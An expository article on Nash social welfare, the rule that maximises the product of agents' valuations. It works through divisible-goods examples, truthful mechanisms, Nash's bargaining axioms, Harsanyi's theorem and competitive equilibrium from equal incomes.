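# Maximising the product of valuations: Nash social welfare, affine maximisers and truthful mechanisms

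## What does it mean to maximise the product of valuations?

Nash social welfare is a measure for ranking the possible outcomes of a collective decision, such as the ways to divide an inheritance or spend a shared budget. It multiplies together the values that each person assigns to an outcome, and outcomes with larger products rank higher. The more familiar measure, utilitarian welfare, adds the values instead. Nash social welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, who studied the product in his work on bargaining. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (Feng, Hu and Li, 2026) lists water allocation and climate agreements among the later applications of Nash social welfare. Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that helps people divide things like inherited furniture, switched to this measure in May 2016, according to *The Unreasonable Fairness of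 Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019).

### Valuations, choice rules and mechanisms

There are $n$ people, called *agents*, numbered 1 to $n$. An *outcome* $a$ is a complete decision, such as a division of all the goods. Agent $i$'s *valuation* $v_i$ assigns a non-negative number $v_i(a)$ to each outcome. In division problems, she usually cares only about the bundle of goods she receives, and her valuation is *additive* if a bundle's value to her is the sum of the values of its goods. If a good is divisible, half of it is worth half as much.

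Only the agent knows her valuation, so whoever picks the outcome must ask her for it, and her answer may be false. A *choice rule* $f$ is a function from the agents' reported valuations to an outcome. A *mechanism* is a choice rule together with what each agent pays or gives up. In the standard model, described in Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, agent $i$ pays a sum of money $p_i$ and tries to maximise $v_i(a) - p_i$.

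A sum of this kind is a *fixed payment*. It is fixed because the agent owes a definite sum for the chosen outcome, however much she really enjoys it, though the amount may depend on what everybody reported. A lawyer's flat fee is a fixed payment, unlike a cut of the compensation.

A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. To put this in symbols, hold the reports of everyone except agent $i$ still. Suppose that the truth would bring her outcome $a$ at a payment of $p$, and that some lie would bring her outcome $b$ at a payment of $q$. Truthfulness requires

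$$v_i(a) - p \;\ge\; v_i(b) - q,$$

whatever her true valuation is, whichever lie she considers and whatever the others report. Her true valuation $v_i$ stands on both sides of the inequality, since a lie changes the outcome and the payment but not what she gets out of them. Economists also call such mechanisms strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

The simplest illustration is an auction of one item that goes to the highest bidder. Bidders have a reason to exaggerate if the winner pays nothing, and to bid low if the winner pays her own bid. William Vickrey's solution was to charge the winner the second-highest bid. If the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the item at a price of 7 and gains her 3, while any bid below 7 gains her nothing. If the best rival bid is 12, she can win only by paying 12 for something worth 10 to her.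 In both cases, bidding 10 does as well as any other bid.

### Three formulas for one ranking

The *Nash product* of an outcome is $\prod_i v_i(a)$. *Nash social welfare* is its $n$-th root, the geometric mean

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n v_i(a)\Big)^{1/n},$$

and many proofs use the sum of logarithms $\sum_i \ln v_i(a)$ instead. As long as all values are positive, these rank outcomes identically. The $n$-th root and the logarithm are both strictly increasing functions, so applying either to the product cannot change which of two outcomes comes out ahead, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

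Caragiannis and colleagues use "Nash welfare" for the product itself, while *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (Viswanathan, 2026) uses it for the geometric mean. The same outcome maximises both, but how close another outcome comes to the maximum depends on which is used. With two agents, an outcome that reaches 75% of the largest product reaches about 87% of the largest geometric mean. The geometric mean is the more natural scale for such comparisons, because doubling the value of each of $n$ agents doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product by $2^n$.

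The geometric mean and its logarithm can also rank lotteries differently. A coin toss between outcomes with geometric means 1 and 9 has an expected geometric mean of 5, which is higher than a certain 4, but its expected logarithm is $\ln 3$, which is lower than $\ln 4$. Viswanathan's algorithm is randomised, but it needs only the fact that if the expected logarithm is at least $t$, the expected geometric mean is at least $e^t$.

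### Two agents and two goods

Two agents share two divisible goods. Agent 1 values them at $(8, 2)$ and agent 2 at $(6, 4)$, so each would give the whole lot a value of 10. Let agent 1 get a share $x$ of the first good and $y$ of the second, and let agent 2 get the rest. Then

$$v_1 = 8x + 2y, \qquad v_2 = 6(1-x) + 4(1-y) = 10 - 6x - 4y.$$

The sum is $10 + 2x - 2y$. It is largest at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, where each good goes to whoever values it more and the values are $(8, 4)$.

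For the product, leave the second good with agent 2 for the moment. With $y = 0$ the product is

$$P(x) = 8x(10 - 6x) = 80x - 48x^2, \qquad P'(x) = 80 - 96x,$$

and $P'(x) = 0$ at $x = 5/6$. The second derivative is $-96$, so this is a maximum. Agent 1 gets five sixths of the first good, and the values are $(6.67, 5)$.

It remains to check that agent 1 should get none of the second good. Logarithms make this easy. The function $L = \ln v_1 + \ln v_2$ is concave in $x$ and $y$, so a point from which no small permitted change raises $L$ is the best point overall. At $x = 5/6$, $y = 0$,

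$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{8}{v_1} - \frac{6}{v_2} = 1.2 - 1.2 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \frac{2}{v_1} - \frac{4}{v_2} = 0.3 - 0.8 < 0.$$

Moving a small amount of the second good to agent 1 would lower $L$, and she has none of it to give up. Each fraction is an agent's gain or loss from a small amount of the good, as a proportion of the value she already has. At the optimum, these proportions are equal for the good that the agents share.

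A third measure, egalitarian welfare, is the value of the worst-off agent. It is largest when the two agents' values are equal, so $8x = 10 - 6x$, which gives $x = 5/7$ and values of about $(5.71, 5.71)$.

| Division | Agent 1's share of the goods | Values | Sum | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | all of the first | (8, 4) | 12 | 32 | 5.66 | 4 |
| Largest product | 5/6 of the first | (6.67, 5) | 11.67 | 33.33 | 5.77 | 5 |
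| Largest minimum | 5/7 of the first | (5.71, 5.71) | 11.43 | 32.65 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Equal split | half of each | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Moving from $(8, 4)$ to $(6.67, 5)$ lowers agent 1's value by 1.33 and raises agent 2's by 1, so the sum falls. But agent 1 loses a sixth of her value while agent 2 gains a quarter of hers, so the product rises. Moving on to $(5.71, 5.71)$ lowers agent 1's value by a seventh and raises agent 2's by a seventh. This multiplies the product by $\frac{6}{7} \cdot \frac{8}{7} = \frac{48}{49}$, so it falls slightly.

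The product sits between the sum and the minimum in a more exact sense as well. Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *The Cost of EFX*, work with the family of *$p$-means*,

$$W_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

in which a smaller $p$ puts more emphasis on equality. At $p = 1$ this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does, and as $p \to -\infty$ it tends to the minimum. The formula has no meaning at $p = 0$ itself, but near zero $v_i^{\,p} \approx 1 + p \ln v_i$, and the limit is the geometric mean. In the example, the best division for a given $p$ satisfies

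$$\frac{v_1}{v_2} = \Big(\frac{4}{3}\Big)^{1/(1-p)}$$

until agent 1 has the whole of the first good. That happens at $p \approx 0.585$, and from there up to $p = 1$ the division is the one that maximises the sum. At $p = 0$ the ratio is $4/3$, and at $p = -1$ it has already dropped to about 1.15.

### When somebody's value is zero

If one agent's value is zero, the product is zero however well everyone else does. In logarithms, her term is $\ln 0$, which is $-\infty$ by convention. Maximising the product therefore means accepting almost any loss to the others to raise the last agent's value above zero.

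*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) gives an example in which maximising the product of valuations greatly reduces their sum. With ten agents and ten indivisible goods, agent 1 values only good 1, at 10. Every other agent $i$ values good $i$ at 1, good $i-1$ at 9, and the rest at 0. Agent 1 must have good 1 to get any value, so agent 2 must have good 2, agent 3 must have good 3, and so on. This is the only allocation that leaves nobody at zero, so it has the largest product. Nine of the ten agents get a value of 1, and the sum is 19. Another allocation still gives good 1 to agent 1 but leaves agent 2 with nothing, gives agents 3 to 10 the good that each values at 9, and gives agent 10 good 10 as well. Its sum is 83, but its product is zero. Compared with this allocation, the product-maximising one gives agent 2 one more unit of value and agents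 3 to 10 eight or nine fewer units each.

When there are fewer indivisible goods than agents, such as one good and two agents, every allocation has a product of zero, so all allocations tie, including the one that leaves every good unallocated. Caragiannis and colleagues call this case very unlikely in practice, but their fairness guarantees would fail without some rule for it. Their rule, which has become the usual one, is to find a largest set of agents who can all get a positive value at the same time, then maximise the product of the values within that set and give nothing to the agents outside it.

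Suppose agents 1 and 2 both want only good A, at values of 5 and 3, and agent 3 values A at 4 and B at 6. At most two agents can get positive value, so the set is either agents 1 and 3 or agents 2 and 3. The repair permits both sets, although the products are 30 and 18. The difference between the products comes entirely from the 5 and the 3, and so from the units in which two different people stated their values. Divisible goods cause far less trouble, since even a small share of a good an agent wants gives her positive value.

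Other authors treat zeros differently. Celine and colleagues also study rules that maximise $\sum_i \ln(v_i + c)$ for a constant $c$. With $c = 1$, a zero adds 0 to the sum instead of $-\infty$, and in the ten-agent example the allocation with sum 83 ranks well above the other. But the choice then depends on the units of each agent's report. For auctions, the rule in *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees* (Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák, 2026) picks a "null" outcome, worth zero to everyone, whenever the largest possible product is zero. This can waste goods that somebody wanted, but it keeps the paper's incentive argument simple.

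### Unequal weights

The agents need not count equally. The *weighted Nash product* gives each agent an exponent $w_i > 0$, set in advance, with the exponents adding up to 1:

$$\prod_i v_i(a)^{w_i}, \qquad \text{or in logarithms} \qquad \sum_i w_i \ln v_i(a).$$

With $w_i = 1/n$ for everyone, this is the ordinary geometric mean. The weighted form goes back to work on two-person bargaining in the 1970s, according to *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* (2024). Work on fair division usually treats the exponents as entitlements, as *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* (2024) does. For example, an heir with a claim to 60% of an estate gets the exponent 0.6.

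In the two-good example, if agent 1 has weight $w$ and agent 2 has $1 - w$, the same calculation gives agent 1 a share $x = 5w/3$ of the first good for $w \le 0.6$. Equal weights give the earlier share of $5/6$. A weight of 0.6 gives her all of the first good, which maximises the sum of valuations, and a weight of $3/7$ gives the division that maximises the minimum valuation.

### What if the reports are false?

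The calculations so far took the valuations as known. Suppose instead that agent 2, whose true values are $(6, 4)$, reports $(7.5, 2.5)$, while agent 1 reports truthfully. The product of the reported valuations is largest when agent 1 gets two thirds of the first good and agent 2 gets the other third and all of the second good. Under her true values, agent 2's share is worth $6 \cdot \frac{1}{3} + 4 = 6$. She would have got only 5 by reporting truthfully, so the rule that maximises the product is not truthful without payments.

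The rule that maximises the sum is not truthful either: agent 1 could report $(80, 20)$ and get both goods. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which generalise the second-price auction, fix this by charging fixed payments that make truth-telling optimal for every agent. Nisan proves that this works for any set of outcomes and any valuations. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) restates the central limit on this approach, Roberts' theorem, which says that with at least three outcomes and no restriction on valuations, fixed payments can make only *affine maximisers* truthful. These are rules that maximise a weighted sum of valuations plus a constant for each outcome. Dobzinski and colleagues show that fixed payments cannot in general secure even a reasonable approximation to the maximum product. The remaining question is whether a rule that maximises the product can be truthful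 under some other kind of charge or for some narrower class of valuations.

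## Why multiply valuations instead of adding them?

If a rule that maximises the product is harder to make truthful than one that maximises the sum, choosing the product needs a justification. The usual one is that the units each agent uses don't affect the product's ranking of outcomes, whereas the sum may favour a different outcome if one agent multiplies all her values by ten. Dobzinski, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations*, compare this to letting each agent state her values in a different currency. They also trace the objective to three separate origins: Nash's theory of bargaining (the earliest), market equilibrium with equal incomes, and proportional fairness in communication networks.

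### Nash's bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a union, or two people with goods to swap. Nash measured how much each person wants an outcome by a number, her *utility*. Utility also represents her attitude to risk, because the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities. If $u$ represents somebody's preferences over lotteries, so does $\alpha u + \beta$ for any $\alpha > 0$. Nash gave the outcome without cooperation a utility of zero, which fixes $\beta$ but leaves the unit arbitrary.

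The available pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ form a set $S$ in the plane. It is convex, because a lottery between two options can reach any point on the line segment between them. Nash also took $S$ to be bounded and to include its boundary, so that the product has a maximum. Which point would two rational and equally skilled bargainers agree on? Nash assumed the following:

- *Pareto condition.* They do not settle on a point if another available point gives both of them more.
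- *Symmetry.* If swapping the two coordinates leaves $S$ unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If they would choose a point from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- *Freedom of units.* Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the agreement. Nash built this into the definition of utility instead of listing it.

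Only the point with the largest product $u_1 u_2$ satisfies all four. The first step of the proof is to choose units in which that point is $(1, 1)$. In the earlier example with two divisible goods, the product is largest at $(6.67, 5)$, so we divide agent 1's values by 6.67 and agent 2's by 5.

In these units, no point of $S$ lies beyond the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Suppose that one did, say $(1+a, 1+b)$ with $a + b > 0$. By convexity, $S$ would also contain the point a small fraction $t$ of the way from $(1,1)$ towards it, where the product is

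$$(1+ta)(1+tb) = 1 + t(a+b) + t^2ab.$$

For small enough $t$ this is more than 1, but 1 was the largest product.

Some large square encloses $S$, has one side on the line and is symmetric about the diagonal $u_1 = u_2$. If the whole square were available, the bargainers would choose a point on the diagonal by symmetry, and the Pareto condition means that point would be the far end, $(1,1)$. Since $S$ lies inside the square and contains $(1,1)$, they also choose $(1,1)$ from $S$, by independence. Changing the units back gives the point with the largest product in the original units. In the two-good example, the boundary of $S$ includes the segment of the line from $(0, 2)$, where agent 2 gets everything, to $(1.2, 0.8)$, where each good goes to the agent who values it more.

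In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. The solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. When the bargainers can also pay each other, and utility is roughly proportional to money, maximising the product also maximises the sum. They make the swap with the largest total gain and use money to split that gain equally.

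Independence is the assumption that has drawn the most objections, and Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, notes that the criticism is long-standing. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and got a different unique solution. Their rule gives both people the same fraction of the most that each could get. In the two-good example each could get at most 10, so the rule picks equal values, $(5.71, 5.71)$. As with Nash's rule, changing the units of either person's valuations doesn't change the chosen outcome. However, the rule doesn't come from a fixed ranking of outcomes, because its choice between two points depends on the most that each person could have got elsewhere in the set.

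### From bargaining to social welfare

Nash's theorem is about what two negotiators would agree on. Kibris (2008) contrasts this with reading bargaining rules as an arbitrator's advice about what the parties ought to do. For social decisions, the second reading is the relevant one, and it has to cover any number of people. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura provided such a version in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979).

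They replaced the outcome without cooperation with an imagined state $x_0$ that is among the worst possible for everybody. It need not be what would happen if talks failed. Society then ranks outcomes by the product of people's gains over this state,

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \big(u_i(a) - u_i(x_0)\big),$$

which is the Nash product if everyone's utility for $x_0$ is zero. Kaneko and Nakamura proved that this is the only ranking that satisfies four axioms, which Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, list as Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and continuity.

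The Pareto axiom requires society to prefer $a$ to $b$ if everybody does. Independence here differs from Nash's assumption of the same name. It requires the social ranking of $a$ and $b$ to depend only on how people feel about $a$, $b$ and the worst state (including lotteries among the three), and not on what $a$ and $b$ are. Anonymity means that swapping two people's preferences does not change the social ranking. Continuity means that a strict social preference survives small enough changes in people's utilities.

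This list does not need to include *scale invariance*, the property that multiplying one agent's valuations by a positive number does not change the choice. The rule has this property automatically because its input is preferences, and two utilities that differ only by a positive factor represent the same preferences.

With scale invariance in hand, a short argument leads to the product. By independence, society only has to compare lists of utilities. Take two agents with positive utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, let $g = \sqrt{u_1u_2}$ be the geometric mean, and let $r = u_1/g$, so that the list is $(rg,\, g/r)$. Suppose that society preferred it to $(g, g)$. Dividing agent 1's utilities by $r$ and multiplying agent 2's by $r$ must preserve this preference, so

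$$(rg,\; g/r) \succ (g,\; g) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (g,\; g) \succ (g/r,\; rg).$$

By anonymity, $(g/r, rg)$ is exactly as good as $(rg, g/r)$. Society would therefore also prefer $(g,g)$ to the original list, which is a contradiction. Assuming instead that society prefers $(g,g)$ leads to a contradiction in the same way. So the two lists are equally good, and by the Pareto axiom, a list with a higher geometric mean is better.

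For $n$ agents, let $r_i = u_i/g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the $u_i$, so the factors $r_i$ multiply to 1. Start with every agent at $g$ and rescale by these factors $n$ times, moving each factor one agent along after each round. Each agent receives every factor once and ends back at $g$, so a strict preference at the start would again lead to a contradiction.

The argument has not used continuity. Continuity extends the ranking to lists that contain a zero. For instance, $(\delta, 5)$ is worse than $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ whenever $5\delta < \varepsilon^2$, so by continuity $(0, 5)$ cannot be better than $(0, 0)$. This is why the Pareto axiom can only apply when everybody gains. Continuity also matters if the agents need not count equally. Without anonymity, society could rank outcomes by agent 1's utility and use agent 2's only to break ties. Continuity rules this out, leaving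 the weighted Nash product.

Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the product by narrowing down a larger family of welfare measures. If the ranking is continuous and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, it must maximise $\sum_i g(u_i)$ for some increasing function $g$. If, in addition, changing everybody's units together makes no difference, and narrowing the gap between two people by moving utility from the better-off to the worse-off never lowers welfare, only the $p$-means with $p \le 1$ and their limit as $p \to -\infty$ remain. Requiring the ranking to stay the same when each person changes her units separately then leaves only the logarithm, and so the product. Envy-freeness up to one good, under which any envy disappears once some single good is removed from the envied bundle, also singles out the logarithm among such sums. The sum of utilities is the only measure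 in Moulin's framework whose ranking stays the same when each person moves her zero separately. The choice between multiplying and adding therefore depends partly on whether we trust people's zeros or their units more.

### Where is zero?

Suppose that agent 2 in the two-good example already owns something worth 2 to her, and that her valuation includes it. With the second good still going to her, the product becomes

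$$8x(12 - 6x) = 96x - 48x^2,$$

which is largest at $x = 1$. Agent 1 now gets all of the first good instead of five sixths, and agent 2's share of the two goods is worth 4 to her instead of 5. The extra 2 hasn't changed how much she wants either good. It has only made each good a smaller proportion of her total. The sum is unaffected, since every division now adds up to 2 more than before.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the case. If the two agents are dividing food and agent 2 already has plenty at home, perhaps she should get less, but if they are dividing their grandmother's furniture, what she already owns seems irrelevant. In division problems, getting none of the goods is at least an obvious candidate for zero.

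Other decisions have no natural zero for valuations. Moulin describes a town on a line from 0 to 1 that must choose where to build a swimming pool, which every resident wants close to home. The natural valuation is minus the distance to the pool, but multiplying negative numbers makes no sense here. One repair is to subtract each resident's distance from 1, and another is to subtract it from the largest distance that she could face. With one resident at 0 and another at $\frac{1}{2}$, maximising the product puts the pool at $\frac{1}{4}$ under the first repair and at $\frac{1}{2}$ under the second.

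Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Stable Matching*, also had to choose where to set the zero. They pair up two groups of $n$ people and value a person's first choice of partner at $n$ and her last choice at 1. If the values ran from $n-1$ down to 0, which would look just as natural, one person paired with her last choice would make the whole product zero.

Amartya Sen raised a moral worry about Nash's zero in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Workers who would starve without a contract may agree to terrible wages, and their agreement does not make the wages fair. The product of gains over the no-contract outcome has this bias, because a starving worker's small gain counts for a lot. Kaneko and Nakamura's imagined worst state avoids the bias, since the zero no longer depends on who would suffer most if talks failed. But someone has to specify the worst state, and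 reasonable people could disagree about it.

We can't do without a zero. In the same book, Sen extended Arrow's impossibility theorem to utilities with no common zero and no common unit. With at least three outcomes, any rule that ranks them for all possible preferences, respects unanimity and compares each pair independently of the other outcomes must make one person a dictator. The product avoids this result only because everyone's zero represents the same state.

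### Does it matter how strongly people care?

Suppose two people share a bottle of painkillers. One is in agony and values the bottle at 1,000, while the other has a mild headache and values it at 1. If the person in agony gets a share $x$ and each person's value is proportional to her share, the product of their values is $1000\,x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = \frac{1}{2}$. Maximising the product would split the bottle equally whatever the two valuations were. If the valuations measure relief from pain, this is a bad answer, and it would be much better to maximise the sum, which means giving the whole bottle to the person in agony.

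The drawback of scale invariance is that the product cannot take into account that one person's whole scale is larger than another's. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality and distribution need comparisons of how strongly different people feel. The product does make one kind of comparison, since it treats doubling one person's value as exactly making up for halving another's.

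The best reply is that this information is often unavailable or unreliable. In Moulin's example, ten people share a room with a radio, and each likes exactly one station. Six like jazz, three like classical music and one likes news. If each person values her station at 1, maximising the sum means playing jazz all day. Maximising the minimum gives each station a third of the time, and maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its fans, which is 60%, 30% and 10%. If the news fan then claims that news is worth 100 to her, maximising the sum means playing news all day, while maximising the product gives the same shares as before. Moulin counts this as a considerable advantage where the numbers express subjective tastes. However, it only prevents an agent from gaining by multiplying all her values by the same number. In the two-good example, agent 2 gained by changing the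 ratio between her two values.

Moulin also gives a case where the product looks wrong. Several boats are sinking and there is time to help only one. Suppose the first boat holds six people, the second three and the third one, and everyone assigns a value of 1 to survival. If the rescuer chooses by lottery, the product of the survival chances is largest when the boats get chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. This saves 4.6 people on average, whereas going straight to the first boat would save six. Moulin finds the sum compelling here, and it is hard to disagree. Oddly, the product gives a better result if the rescuer cannot use a lottery. Every choice then leaves somebody with a value of zero, so every product is zero. The usual way to break such ties is to first maximise the number of people with a positive value, which sends help to the first boat.

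### Harsanyi's theorem and the coin toss

The best-known argument for the sum is also about lotteries. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. These assumptions imply that society maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities.

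To see why, let $W(u)$ be society's utility for a lottery that gives people the expected utilities $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$. Nothing else about the lottery can matter, because society is indifferent whenever everyone is. A coin toss between a lottery with the list $u$ and one with the list $u'$ gives everybody the average of the two. Society also follows expected utility, so it values the toss at the average of $W(u)$ and $W(u')$. Therefore

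$$W\Big(\frac{u + u'}{2}\Big) = \frac{W(u) + W(u')}{2},$$

and the same holds for lotteries with uneven odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. If society must also agree with everyone's strict preferences, positive weights will do. As a choice rule, this is an affine maximiser with no separate constants for the outcomes.

The product must therefore violate one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and which one depends on how we apply it when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two people want the same indivisible good. Outcome $A$ gives it to the first person, outcome $B$ gives it to the second, and $C$ is a guaranteed compromise that both value at 0.4.

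| Option | Expected values | Sum | Product of expected values | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between $A$ and $B$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $C$ | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The product of expected values ranks the coin toss above both $A$ and $B$. A society that follows expected utility cannot do this, because if $A$ and $B$ are equally good, a toss between them must be exactly as good as either. The expected product follows expected utility, but it ranks $C$ above the coin toss, although both people would rather have the toss. The same happens when no valuation is zero. A toss between $(9, 1)$ and $(1, 9)$ gives each person an expected value of 5, but its expected product is 9, while a certain $(4, 4)$ has a product of 16.

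An *ex ante* criterion evaluates people's prospects before the outcome is known, and an *ex post* criterion evaluates the results. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can satisfy both kinds of criterion when the probabilities are known. Harsanyi's theorem shows that it must use a weighted sum to do so. Kaneko and Nakamura chose the ex ante version of the product, as did Ahmed and Ghasemi, whose algorithm learns from several users' choices and maximises the product of their expected scores.

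Peter Diamond defended the preference for the coin toss in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. He accepted expected utility for individuals but not for society. Handing the good to the first person gives the second no chance of getting it, while a toss gives her a fair one, so he argued that society should strictly prefer the toss even if it is indifferent to who ends up with the good. The product of expected values is higher under the toss, but the sum is the same either way.

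This position has a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose the first person has won but has not yet received the good. Counting from now, giving it to her has a product of zero and another toss has a product of 0.25, so the rule would recommend tossing again after every toss. Diamond's defenders can answer that the second person has already had her chance, and that society should remember this. That seems right, but it means judging an outcome partly by its history, which a list of present values leaves out. A defender of Harsanyi can use the same idea. If winning a fair toss is a different outcome from simply being handed the good, people may value the two differently, and the sum can then favour the toss.

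Another dispute is about what Harsanyi's numbers mean. They represent people's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this worry "the standard objection". Mongin (1994) recounts that Sen wanted an axiomatisation that starts from independently formulated utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) replied by starting with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of such utilities. They showed that if this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, any social observer who meets them must use a weighted version of the same sum. However, Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. If one person's utilities become ten times larger, dividing her weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the weights requires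 the comparison between people that the product avoids.

The theorem is also consistent with multiplying valuations. Suppose each person's utility for lotteries is the logarithm of her valuation, so that she is indifferent between a valuation of 3 for certain and a coin toss between 1 and 9. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities is then $\sum_i w_i \ln v_i(a)$, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the weighted Nash product.

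## What fairness does the product guarantee?

Harsanyi's theorem and the axioms behind the product are about how society should rank outcomes. An heir is more likely to ask whether her share of the inheritance was fair, and whether her brother did better. Maximising the product guarantees quite a lot on both counts, and most of the guarantees follow from a single inequality.

### Proportional fairness

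Suppose that the goods are divisible and the valuations are additive. Let $v_i^*$ be agent $i$'s value for an allocation with the largest product, and let $v_i$ be her value for some other allocation. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from the first allocation to the second changes her value to $v_i^* + t(v_i - v_i^*)$. At $t = 0$, the sum of logarithms therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i \ln\big(v_i^* + t(v_i - v_i^*)\big)\Big|_{t=0} = \sum_i \frac{v_i - v_i^*}{v_i^*}.$$

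This rate cannot be positive, because a small move would then raise the product. Therefore

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i - v_i^*}{v_i^*} \le 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sum_i \frac{v_i}{v_i^*} \le n.$$

The first sum adds up the agents' proportional gains and losses. An allocation is *proportionally fair* if no alternative makes this total positive. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) traces the idea to Kelly's 1997 work on congestion in communication networks, where it has become the standard way to share bandwidth.

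In the earlier example with two divisible goods, the product is largest at values of $(6.67, 5)$. Switching to an equal split, with values $(5, 5)$, would lower agent 1's value by 25% and leave agent 2's unchanged. Switching to $(8, 4)$, which has the largest sum, would raise agent 1's value by 20% and lower agent 2's by 20%, so the percentage changes add up to zero.

Conversely, if the ratios $v_i/v_i^*$ average at most 1, their geometric mean is also at most 1, so the alternative cannot have a larger product. The proportionally fair allocations are therefore exactly those that maximise the product.

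The inequality implies that each of the $n$ agents gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods. If the alternative gives everything to agent $i$, every other agent's ratio is zero, so the inequality becomes $v_i(\text{everything})/v_i^* \le n$. In the two-good example, agent 2 values all the goods at 10 and gets exactly 5.

### Prices and equal incomes

A market with equal budgets also leads to the same allocation. Each agent gets one unit of toy money, which is worthless outside this market, and each good has a price. If every agent buys the best bundle she can afford, and together they buy exactly the goods available, the result is a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. In the 1970s, the economist Hal Varian proposed it as a fair way to divide goods.

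Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had already shown in 1959 how to find such an equilibrium. Let $v_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s value for the whole of good $j$, let $x_{ij}$ be the share of it that she gets, and let $b_i$ be her budget. The Eisenberg–Gale programme is

$$\max \; \sum_i b_i \ln u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i = \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1, \qquad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

With all budgets equal to 1, this is just the problem of maximising the product. Each good $j$ has a multiplier $p_j$, which measures how fast the objective would rise if there were slightly more of the good. According to the optimality conditions in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017), the best allocation satisfies

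$$\frac{v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \qquad \text{with equality if agent } i \text{ gets some of good } j.$$

Now treat $p_j$ as the price of good $j$. Agent $i$ spends $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}/u_i = 1$, which is her whole budget. She could not have spent it better, because any bundle with shares $y_j$ that costs at most 1 is worth

$$\sum_j v_{ij}y_j \;\le\; u_i \sum_j p_j y_j \;\le\; u_i$$

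to her. The agents also buy up every good that has a positive price, so the allocation and the prices form an equilibrium. *Matching Markets* (2021) adds that every equilibrium solves the programme. Several allocations may do so, but the prices and each agent's value are the same in all of them.

In the two-good example, the prices are 1.2 for the first good and 0.8 for the second, the same numbers that appeared earlier as proportional gains. Agent 1 spends all her money on five sixths of the first good. Agent 2 buys the remaining sixth for 0.2 and the second good for 0.8. Agent 1 gets 6.67 units of value per unit of money from the first good and only 2.5 from the second, so she has no reason to buy the second. Agent 2 gets 5 units of value per unit of money from either good.

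An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to her own. An equilibrium from equal incomes is envy-free, since everyone could afford anyone else's bundle and chose not to buy it. In the example, agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 3.33, half as much as her own. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 5, the same as her own.

Neither maximising the sum nor maximising the minimum guarantees this protection. Under the division with the largest sum, agent 2 values their own bundle at 4 and agent 1's at 6. The division with the largest minimum causes no envy here, but it can in other cases. If two agents value a single divisible good at 1 and 9, the minimum is largest when the first agent gets 90% of it, and the second agent will envy her.

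If some agents have a stronger claim than others, we can give them larger budgets of toy money. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) uses the budgets as exponents, which gives the weighted Nash product. An agent with a smaller budget may then envy one with a larger budget.

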